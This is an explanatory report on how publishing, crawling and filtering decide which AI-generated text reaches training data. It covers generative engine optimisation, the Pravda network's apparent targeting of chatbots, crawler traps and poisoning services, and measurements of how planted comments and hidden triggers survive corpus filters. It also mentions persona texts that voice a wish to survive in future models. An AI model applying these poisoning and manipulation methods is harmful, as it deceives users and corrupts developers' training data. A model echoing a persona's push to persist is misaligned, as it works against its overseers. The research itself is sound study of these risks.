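| Journalist | An editor's approval | Usable articles, on time | Invented quotes, wrong figures |
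| Programmer | Passing tests, sometimes a review | Code that works | Untested faults, clumsy code |
| Image hobbyist | Personal taste | Attractive or striking pictures | Factual mistakes |
| Researcher | Wish for fluent English | Clear, formal prose | Repetitive vocabulary |

Each check covers only some features of the output. A program can pass its tests with long-winded comments, and an editor who checks an article's facts may leave its chatbot phrasing alone. Features that nobody checks reach the public about as often as the model produces them, unless they tend to occur with something people select for.

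Careful publishers also reduce their influence on the next model when they throw output away. Suppose a careful writer and a spammer each generate 1,000 drafts. If the writer publishes one in ten and the spammer publishes everything, the writer's standards affect only 100 of the 1,100 texts a crawler can find.

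## Publishers who write for crawlers and chatbots

Some publishers write mainly for models, so their pages can succeed without human visitors. A software company may want chatbots to recommend its product, a propagandist may want them to repeat a claim, and an opponent of AI may want to spoil a developer's training data.

### Live search and training

A page can influence a chatbot through live search. When a user asks about something recent or a product to buy, the chatbot often searches the web, reads some of the results and writes an answer with links. The text of those pages becomes part of the prompt, but the model's parameters don't change. A new page can therefore affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it, but the effect ends when the page drops out of the results.

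Influencing a model through its training data is slower and less certain than influencing it through search results. A crawler has to copy the page, the filters have to keep it, and a developer has to train a new model on the data. Even then, the page is one among a huge number, and others may contradict it. If the page does have an effect, the model can repeat its claims without searching, even after the page is gone.

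Most of the evidence on these publishers concerns live search. Their pages can still end up in training data, because crawlers copy them whether or not a chatbot cites them.

### Generative engine optimisation

Marketers use the term generative engine optimisation (GEO) for changing web pages so that AI search tools mention or cite them more. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results, with one of them rewritten, and measured how much of the answer drew on that page. The best methods increased a page's visibility by up to 40%.

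Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, on a measure that gives earlier passages more weight. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that people often present this figure as a promise of high rankings in ChatGPT. The experiment couldn't show whether a search tool would find the page, because the model had already received it.

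Martinez splits the chance that an AI search tool cites a page into three factors:

P(cited) = P(tool searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

Suppose these are 40%, 5% and 12%. The tool then cites the page in 0.24% of its answers. A rewrite that raises the last factor by 40% would increase this to about 0.34%. But if the rewrite also makes the page harder to find, cutting the second factor by 30%, the gain disappears. SAGEO Arena, a test that included the search stage, found a loss of this kind. After the main text of pages was rewritten, they appeared in the top 20 results about 9% less often, and the tool cited them 6% less often.

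Common GEO advice also does poorly on real AI search tools. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. Pages with an FAQ block had 18% more citations than other pages, but these blocks are more common on websites that chatbots cite often for other reasons. Among pages of the same website, those with an FAQ block had 3% fewer citations, a difference that could be due to chance.

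Only two page features passed all the study's tests: a title and a paragraph that closely matched users' questions. Page features explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site, compared with 32% for how often and how high its search tool ranked a page. The study used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

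Stronger methods can improve a page's ranking once a chatbot has the page. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), Kong, Wang and colleagues invented 80 brands and published six web pages for each, one original and five rewritten by different methods. All six described the same product at almost the same price. The researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked for a ranking. The page rewritten with a method called CORE came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% by chance.

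CORE revises a text in response to a language model's rankings, so a model helps choose what gets published, much as the shop owner chooses among ten drafts. Models don't all rank texts the same way, however. Claude, which received the texts directly, gave CORE's versions the worst average rank of the six. ChatGPT's result may also make CORE look better than it is, because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings in the final round of revisions.

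Another of the five methods adds statistics to a page. An automated check flagged all 80 product descriptions produced this way for numbers that contradicted the product's specifications or had no basis in them. A marketer judged only on how often chatbots mention a brand has little reason to remove such numbers unless customers complain.

There is little evidence that GEO brings in customers. Martinez describes one website where visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some of its pages, but visits to the unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold. Gains can also shrink as competitors adopt the same methods.

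### Why marketers might want to be in training data

Chatbots can recommend a brand from memory. Chen and Koudas found that in 46% of cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand. The model's memory also affected its searches. ChatGPT wrote a brand into its search terms 67% of the time if it already associated that brand with the question, and 11% of the time otherwise.

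A company that could strengthen that association through training might therefore benefit both in answers from memory and in live search. Chen and Koudas present this as a hypothesis. Well-known brands are also bigger and have more written about them, and the study didn't test whether publishing more pages changes what a later model remembers.

A chatbot won't necessarily recommend a product it recognises. Martinez reviews a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when asked about them by name, but the products came up in only 3.3% of its answers to general questions about what to use.

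### AI-generated sources in AI search

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search tools cite AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the Pangram detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

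The true share may be higher. When the researchers tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it classified 31% as human-written. Some of those articles may have been written by people, so this is only a rough estimate of how much AI-generated text Pangram misses.

Most of the AI-generated sources were on obscure websites. The 25 most-cited domains, including Wikipedia and several government sites, received 24% of all citations but accounted for 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. Factually.co, which had 28 of the AI-generated pages, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so in this case one AI tool was citing another's output.

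These results don't show that AI search tools prefer AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 33% of English-only web pages in August 2026 were AI-generated, twice the audit's share, though they also counted AI-edited pages. He and Govindan classified 13.6% of the websites that Bing's ordinary search linked to in 2025 as AI-dominated. The publishers also may not have had chatbots in mind, because a health blog generated to attract Google users can turn up in a chatbot's search too. The audit didn't check whether the cited pages were accurate.

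### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own. Much of its text may therefore not be AI-generated, but the network is the best-known case of publishing that seems to be aimed at models.

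Few people appear to read the Pravda network. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". This is an inference about motive, and the operators may also have other goals. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda pages, which could help material from sanctioned outlets such as RT get around restrictions. The citations could also give the network's claims another route into training data.

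In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers and debunked them in 48%. The remaining answers were inconclusive.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots several times each from Britain and Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims. Pravda sites were linked in 34 answers (8%), but just four of those 34 used the links to support a false claim.

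All 34 came from prompts about obscure claims, such as specific stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none from prompts about widely debunked ones. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Their own study was small and was done in a single day.

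The data-void explanation doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist can deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers. It does suggest that most users, who ask about better-known subjects, will rarely see the network's claims. Later studies also produced very different results depending on what they asked:

| Study | What the questions covered | Answers that supported or repeated the claims |
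|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% |

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). One in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% directly refuted them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest figure, but it tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large and also counted claims that are contested rather than false.

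Chatbots do better on more prominent stories. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

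None of these results shows that the network has changed a model through training, because live search could explain all of them. A direct test would compare models trained with and without the network's pages, with search switched off. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data as a precaution. They knew of no earlier model filtered for Russian propaganda in this way. Such filtering can't stop a chatbot from finding the pages through live search.

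### Pages meant to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data

Some opponents of AI publish text that they hope crawlers will copy. Artists object to models that imitate their style or use their art without consent, and many fear losing work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 that discussed or proposed actions against AI. Only 151 of these were about data poisoning, or publishing material intended to make models worse. Many more were about tools that subtly alter artists' images to protect them from AI training.

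The study followed the output of two kinds of text-generating tools. A crawler trap, such as Nepenthes or Iocaine, generates endless pages of nonsense to waste a crawler's time. A poisoning service, such as Poison Fountain, produces fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. The researchers checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found a made-up fact, broken logic or a similar error in 68% of them.

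Common Crawl has saved some of this material. Between January and June 2026 it stored 564 different documents from three sites that Reddit users had identified. Nepenthes produced 495 of them, a blogger's homemade trap 55, and Poison Fountain 14. The researchers found another 4,353 on two sites run by Iocaine's developer, and counted these separately because no Reddit post in their data mentioned the two sites. Even if all these documents were in a single monthly snapshot of about two billion pages, they would make up roughly one page in 400,000.

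Of the 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl saved in two of its 2025 crawls, one also passed the filters for the corpus FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues found it by searching FineWeb's more than 443 million documents from those crawls. The page contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population".

A single page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a large model. A small number of documents can matter if someone designs them to work together. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The Nepenthes pages are random text with no shared trigger. Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on the tools' output, so they can't say whether Poison Fountain's more plausible errors have any effect.

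Supporters are more confident than this evidence justifies. In the Reddit community devoted to Poison Fountain, 40% of discussions included a claim that it works, and 16% included doubts. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts.

### Posts for chatbot personas and by AI agents

Some people publish text on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character that a model takes on over long conversations. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects examples from Reddit and elsewhere, including manifestos posted in a persona's name and "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. Seeds don't need to be in training data to work, but crawlers can copy them like any other public post.

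The posts are real, but it is harder to establish why people publish them. If a persona's text expresses a wish to survive in future models, the model may be continuing a story that the user started. The user still decides whether to publish the text, and may do so out of attachment to the persona or because they believe it is conscious. Lopez went looking for such cases, so her examples can't show how common they are.

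AI agents can also post without a person approving each text. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was built for AI agents to post and people to watch. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an AI had written a post. A Moltbook post about agents' secret plans could therefore come from a person pretending to be an agent, an agent told by its owner to write something dramatic, or an agent imitating science fiction unprompted.

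## What crawlers and data filters keep

Crawlers and data filters select which published text enters training data. Developers built most of the filters to remove junk and repetition, not AI text, but the filters still affect how much AI text gets through and which kind. The evidence comes mainly from open corpora such as FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma, whose methods are public. Commercial laboratories may filter differently.

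### Which pages crawlers copy

Common Crawl can't copy the whole web, so it chooses which websites to visit and how many pages to take from each. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) reports that Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for websites many others can reach in a few links. This should favour human writing, because Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was less than half as common on the most central websites as on the least central. However, they used a different centrality score, PageRank, and sampled only pages that Common Crawl had already copied, so they couldn't test whether the pages it leaves out contain even more AI text.

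Central websites aren't necessarily well written. Ostendorff, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, studied 5.65 million sites and found almost no correlation (−0.08) between how completely the foundation had crawled a site and the share of the site's pages that a strict quality filter kept.

Website owners can also block AI crawlers, and more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to do so by July 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has a reason to block them, while a software firm that wants chatbots to recommend its product has a reason to let them in. Human-written sites plausibly block crawlers more often than AI-dominated ones, which would raise the AI share of what crawlers can collect, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the two groups.

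### Text extraction and rule-based filters

Extraction software takes the main text from a page's code and drops menus, footers and other clutter. Common Crawl saves the code without running its scripts, so pages that load their text through scripts yield little, as He and Govindan note. Scripts also load automated ads, so almost none of these are saved. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined more than a million ad slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text ads. An AI-written article can therefore enter a corpus without the ads that paid for it.

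Simple rules then remove much of the remaining junk. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb excludes adult sites on a blocklist, pages that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English, and documents with a lot of repeated text. It also excludes documents in which no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation or at least 67% are shorter than 30 characters. Dolma has similar rules and also excludes texts with too few common English words or too many lines that start with a bullet point.

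A how-to guide from a chatbot usually consists of complete, punctuated sentences, so it should pass these rules easily. A chatbot answer pasted as one long bulleted list is more likely to fail, and so is a shop page made up of short labels. Human writing that breaks the rules on purpose, such as some poetry, can fail too.

Of the 50 million pages that He and Govindan took from Common Crawl, 92% had English text, 32% also had at least 200 tokens, and 27% also passed Dolma's rules. The length requirement removed far more pages than Dolma's rules did. It probably also raised the share of AI pages among those left, since AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones.

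Every AI-dominated site in the results had at least 15 pages that passed all these checks. Rules like these let such sites through, but the figures don't show whether AI pages pass more often than human ones.

An English filter has a more predictable effect. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates, keeping only English pages raises the AI share from 23.6% to 32.8%. If the filter also keeps pages that mix English with another language, the share rises to about 28%, because only 20.2% of the mixed pages contain AI text. English-only pages make up 35.9% of the total and mixed pages 25.0%.

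None of these rules checks whether a text is true or makes sense. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a full stop to each paragraph of nonsense text from a crawler trap raised the text's survival rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

### Removing copies

Web pages often exist in many near-identical copies, and developers remove most of them so that a model doesn't train on the same text repeatedly. A common method, MinHash, estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used sequences of 13 words to clean the French data for a French-English language model. Their software turned each document's sequences into 16 groups of eight numbers and treated two documents as copies if all eight numbers matched in at least one group.

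Suppose two documents share a fraction s of all the different sequences found in either one. The chance that the software treats them as copies is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

The deduplication filter has about a 95% chance of matching two documents that share 80% of their 13-word sequences, but only a 6% chance when they share half. Even light rewording can reduce that share to zero. If a writer replaces every tenth word, any run of 13 words contains at least one replacement, so the two versions have no sequence in common.

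Publishers who copy text word for word, as the Pravda network does with its republished articles, therefore lose most of their share of the corpus. Deduplication affects a publisher much less if a model writes each page afresh. The owner of the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites could have hundreds of posts with nearly the same advice about eggs, and MinHash would keep them all if the wording differed enough. Before language models, the work of rewording a page grew in proportion to the number of versions.

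How widely developers search for duplicates also affects what a dataset keeps. FineWeb was deduplicated only within each Common Crawl snapshot, so a page that stayed online through ten snapshots can appear ten times. This favours older pages, which are more often human-written.

The English data in Godey and colleagues' study came from a corpus whose makers had searched for duplicates across all 99 snapshots together, which removed 80% of the text. Godey and colleagues then followed the makers' advice and repeated documents that originally had many copies, restoring some of the weight of widely copied text.

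### Quality classifiers

The last filter is usually a small classifier that gives each document a quality score. Its effect on AI text depends on the examples developers trained it on.

DCLM's classifier learned partly from AI-generated examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the developers trained it to tell good text from random web pages. The good examples were model-written instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. DCLM keeps only the top-scoring 10% of documents that have passed the earlier filters, according to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025). A web page that reads like a chatbot's answer resembles some of the good examples, so it should tend to score higher than a page with the same information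 in another style.

Other developers use a language model to grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to imitate the grades. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to imitate a Llama model's ratings of educational value. Godey and colleagues used a Llama model to label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, based on criteria such as accuracy, clarity, coherence and grammar. Chatbots usually write clear and grammatical prose even when they get facts wrong, so these criteria might also favour AI text.

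Quality scores depend on more than the value of a page's content. Godey and colleagues found that quality classifiers give very high scores to questions that have leaked onto the web from benchmarks, the standard tests for language models. Developers who keep only the top-scoring pages may therefore accidentally fill their corpus with test questions. Much of the text used as good examples to train DCLM's classifier is in question-and-answer form, which might partly explain its high scores for these questions.

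*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests style more directly. A language model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same, and three classifiers scored both versions from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to 1.5 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and to 1.6 with the other two. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of pages went from failing the usual cut-off of 3 to passing it. With FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the average rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

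Part of the problem seems to come from the grades that the classifiers imitate. When people graded 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

A model wrote all the Wikipedia-style versions, so the experiment is also a partial test of AI prose. The scores might have risen because the text resembled an encyclopedia or because a model had written it. Separating these explanations would require Wikipedia-style rewrites by people, or AI rewrites in some other style.

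By contrast, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* that a similar filtering process kept more of the human text than of the text from a single model. They collected YouTube comments that people had written in 2018 and 2019, had 35 language models comment on the same videos, joined the comments into longer documents, and applied filters based on those used for real corpora. When several models wrote about different aspects of a video, their comments survived about as well as human ones.

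Tripto and colleagues attribute the better survival to variety. Their process removed documents with similar meanings as well as similar wording, so a model that keeps making the same remark loses more of its text. Most of the surviving text from models without assigned aspects was rated in the medium quality tier, while human text was spread more widely. But comments on a video trailer are very different from a plumber's web page or a guide to boiling eggs, and web publishers don't usually ask several models to write about the same thing.

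None of these studies settles whether quality classifiers favour AI-written pages. Researchers could test this directly by running classifiers on human and AI pages of the same type, length and subject, and comparing how many pass. Even a modest difference would change the share of AI pages in the filtered data. For example, if 24% of pages contain AI text and a classifier keeps 10% of the others, keeping 12% of the AI pages would raise their share to 27%, and keeping 20% would raise it to 39%.

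Any classifier bias would probably affect whole websites. Ostendorff found that differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores across ten classifiers. A site owner who uses one prompt for 20,000 posts could therefore see most of them pass or most of them fail.

Ostendorff also proposes using these scores during crawling. The crawler would sample three pages from each site, then copy many more from the sites that scored best. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per page copied as crawling every site equally. A classifier's bias would then also affect which pages enter the archive.

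### How often planted comments survive

Graf and colleagues measured the whole path from web page to corpus for comments planted on other people's pages to influence a model. They took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with their own question-and-answer pairs, and put the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, without posting anything on real websites.

They divided the chance that a planted comment ends up in the corpus into three parts:

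P(in corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes filters)

Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 0.13% of Common Crawl documents have comments that survive both steps.

General rules kept 28.8% of the pages, English filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall. These filters accept or reject whole pages, and the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it. Repeatedly revising the comments with help from GPT-4.1 didn't significantly improve their chances of being kept.

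The 0.13% estimate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments. Graf and colleagues counted commenting systems and found that only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would reach about 0.03% of documents.

Even 0.03% would be a large number of pages. At the 0.13% rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which was enough to plant a hidden trigger in earlier experiments. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would post far fewer than 190,000 comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They also note that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Comparing that figure with the 0.13% understates the possible effect, because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the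 finished corpus.

These figures apply only to inserted comments. Whole AI-written pages could be kept at very different rates, because they don't need a comment section and the filters would score the AI text itself instead of an article with a comment below it.

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether planted comments affect them. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without planted comments did so 52% to 55% of the time.

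At the highest dose, the comments raised this rate by about 20 percentage points in models of every size. Instruction tuning, which contained no planted text, removed much of the effect:

| Model size (parameters) | Increase after pretraining | Increase after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
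| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. If the trend continues, tuning would remove nearly all of it from commercial models, which are far larger. But the largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, and the experiments measured a preference between two brands. Tuning might remove more or less of a habit of style or tone.

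Even when one token in 100,000 was planted, the biggest model's preference rose by 11.2 points after pretraining, compared with 3.0 points in the smallest model.

### When developers rewrite pages or generate their own text

Developers can have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, or generate new training text. If developers choose the style of that text themselves, publishers' choices might matter much less.

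*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic text as a standard component of training and notes that developers rephrased two trillion tokens for the Nemotron-CC corpus. In the paper's experiments, models trained on web pages rewritten as maths problems, tables, FAQs or tutorials did better on tests than models trained on the best filtered web corpus tested. The rewriting prompt affected results more than any other choice, and the quality of the original pages made little difference as long as the training data also included good web text.

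*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and uses no web crawls. The researchers generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDFs. But it did much worse than other small models on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

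Even this approach depends on what people publish. The researchers generated about 100 examples from each passage, so an AI-invented fact that Wikipedia's editors missed could appear in the training data many times. Most rewriting projects start from ordinary web pages, where nobody checks the facts.

Rewriting can also bring back pages that the filters rejected. Nguyen and colleagues had a Llama model improve documents that had passed the basic rules, then kept the top-scoring 10% of the new versions. About 82% of the rewritten text they added came from pages that DCLM's quality filter would have discarded. Adding the rewritten text to good web text raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average test score by 2.5 percentage points. In smaller models, rewritten text alone did worse than good web text alone, so developers still have a reason to include original pages.

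To test whether planted text survives rewriting, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. The planted claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, the question-and-answer format in 34.3%, and strings of random characters in about 1%.

Rewriting therefore seems to remove much of a publisher's style but keep most of the content. A Wikipedia-style paraphrase would probably drop the word "gorgeous" from the shop owner's mug description, but it could easily keep a false claim that the mug is dishwasher-safe. Publishers' choice of topics would also survive. However, Graf and colleagues tested only paraphrasing, and turning a page into a maths problem might lose more of its claims.

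## The objective that publishers' choices impose

An output reaches a training corpus only if someone publishes it, a crawler copies it and the filters keep it. Each step favours some outputs over others, and multiplying these effects gives one number per output. Outputs with higher numbers become more common in the next model's writing. Ordinary training on published text therefore has the same result as training with a reward that nobody designed.

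### The selection weight as a hidden reward

Let p(x) be the share of output x among everything a model writes. The selection weight w(x) is the average number of copies of x that reach the corpus each time the model writes it:

w(x) = P(published) × copies online × P(crawled) × P(kept)

Each factor applies only to outputs that got through the step before. The figures below are invented, for two descriptions of the same product:

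| Step | Enthusiastic description | Cautious description | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone publishes it | 10% | 2% | 5 | 1.61 |
| Pages that carry it | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Chance that a crawler copies each page | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Chance that filters keep each copy | 10% | 12% | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Weight w(x) | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 10 | 2.30 |

The crawler and the filters slightly favour the cautious description here, but the enthusiastic one still has ten times the weight.

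The share of x among the selected outputs is

q(x) = p(x)w(x) / Z

where Z is the average weight over everything the model writes. Only relative weights matter. If crawlers copied half as many pages of every kind, all the weights would halve and q(x) would stay the same. Dividing w(x) by Z tells how overrepresented an output is. For the gushing mug descriptions in the earlier example, the result is 6.5.

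A model that trained only on selected outputs, and learned them perfectly, would write x with probability q(x). Developers can reach the same result in a very different way, by rewarding a model for some outputs and penalising it for drifting too far from its old behaviour. They usually measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The tuned model π then maximises

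average reward − β × KL(π, p)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best possible π is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward for output x. If β is 1 and the reward is log w(x), this becomes p(x)w(x), the distribution of the selected outputs.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the general result. With log w(x) as the reward, the main step is to rewrite what the tuned model maximises:

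average of log w(x) − KL(π, p) = log Z − KL(π, q)

Log Z doesn't depend on π, so the right-hand side is largest when KL(π, q) is zero, which happens only when π equals q.

Training a model on published text has the same result as giving it log w(x) points for each output while penalizing it for departing from its previous behavior. Log w(x) is therefore the implicit objective of the process, although nobody set up a scoring system. The enthusiastic description gets 2.3 points more than the cautious one. Because logarithms turn products into sums, each step adds its own bonus or penalty, as the last column of the table shows.

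The equivalence doesn't show that publishers share a goal, because any difference between what a model writes and what the corpus contains will correspond to some set of weights, even if it arises by accident. The equivalence becomes useful once there is evidence about the weights, for example that advertising income raises the weights of alarming health articles.

The penalty matters as much as the reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that without it, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring output over and over. A single round of training on selected text has the penalty built in, so it changes how often the model writes each output without reducing the model to only one.

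In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) reach a related result for the shorter training stages after pretraining. They treat selection as a reward that few outputs receive, and show that training on the selected examples maximises a lower bound on the average reward. Weighting the examples unequally tightened the bound and could improve the results, so plain training on selected data achieves only part of what direct reward training can.

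### Choosing among several candidates

People who choose among drafts or pictures compare them with each other, so an output's weight depends on its competition. Ferbach and colleagues model a person who sees K outputs and keeps one. Each output has a reward r(x) that represents how much people like it, and the chance of keeping candidate k is

exp(r(xₖ)) / [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

If two pictures' rewards differ by 1.61, people pick the better-liked one five times out of six. The formula allows for people who sometimes pick the picture most others would reject.

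Selection can make an output at most K times as common. Someone who keeps one picture in four, for example, can make a kind of picture at most four times as common. A small K therefore limits how far each round of selection can move the model. As K grows, w(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by the average of exp(r) over all outputs. In that limit, log w(x) equals r(x) plus a constant, so the implicit objective is the preferences of the people choosing.

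The effect builds up if each new model trains only on outputs selected from the previous one. After t rounds with a very large K, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t × r(x)), where p₀ is the first model. Tuning the first model directly on people's preferences gives the same result if the penalty β is 1/t. For example, ten rounds of publishing and retraining are equivalent to one round of preference tuning with a penalty of 1/10.

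Ferbach and colleagues also prove a minimum for how fast the average of exp(r) rises in each round:

rise in the average ≥ (K − 1)/K × variance / maximum

The variance and maximum are also those of exp(r). The more a model's outputs vary in appeal, the faster the model changes. Over many rounds, the average approaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero. Only the outputs tied for the highest reward remain, in their original proportions to one another. Selection can't add anything the first model couldn't write.

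The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. In each round, their image model generated 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an aeroplane, aeroplanes crowded out the other nine classes within ten rounds.

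In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Similarly, a web publisher who prefers clear, confident text might end up favouring subjects on which a chatbot sounds confident.

### How promotional text spreads

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are promotional and people publish them five times as often as other outputs. Promotional text then makes up about 36% of what people publish (10 × 5 = 50, and 50 / (50 + 90) ≈ 36%).

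If the next model trains only on this text and people choose the same way again, the share rises to 74%, then to 93% after another round. The ratio of promotional to other text grows fivefold each time, from 1:9 to 5:9, 25:9 and 125:9. The share rises fastest when the two kinds of text are nearly equal, which is also when the variance is highest.

Human text slows this down a great deal. If 75% of the corpus is human text of which 10% is promotional, the share after one round is

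0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 36% ≈ 16%

It then rises to 20% and settles near 22%. The human text pulls the share back towards 10% in every round, until that pull balances the publishers' preference. The table shows the same calculation for other mixtures:

| Human text in the corpus | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 23% | 35% | 45% |
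| 25% | 29% | 53% | 72% |
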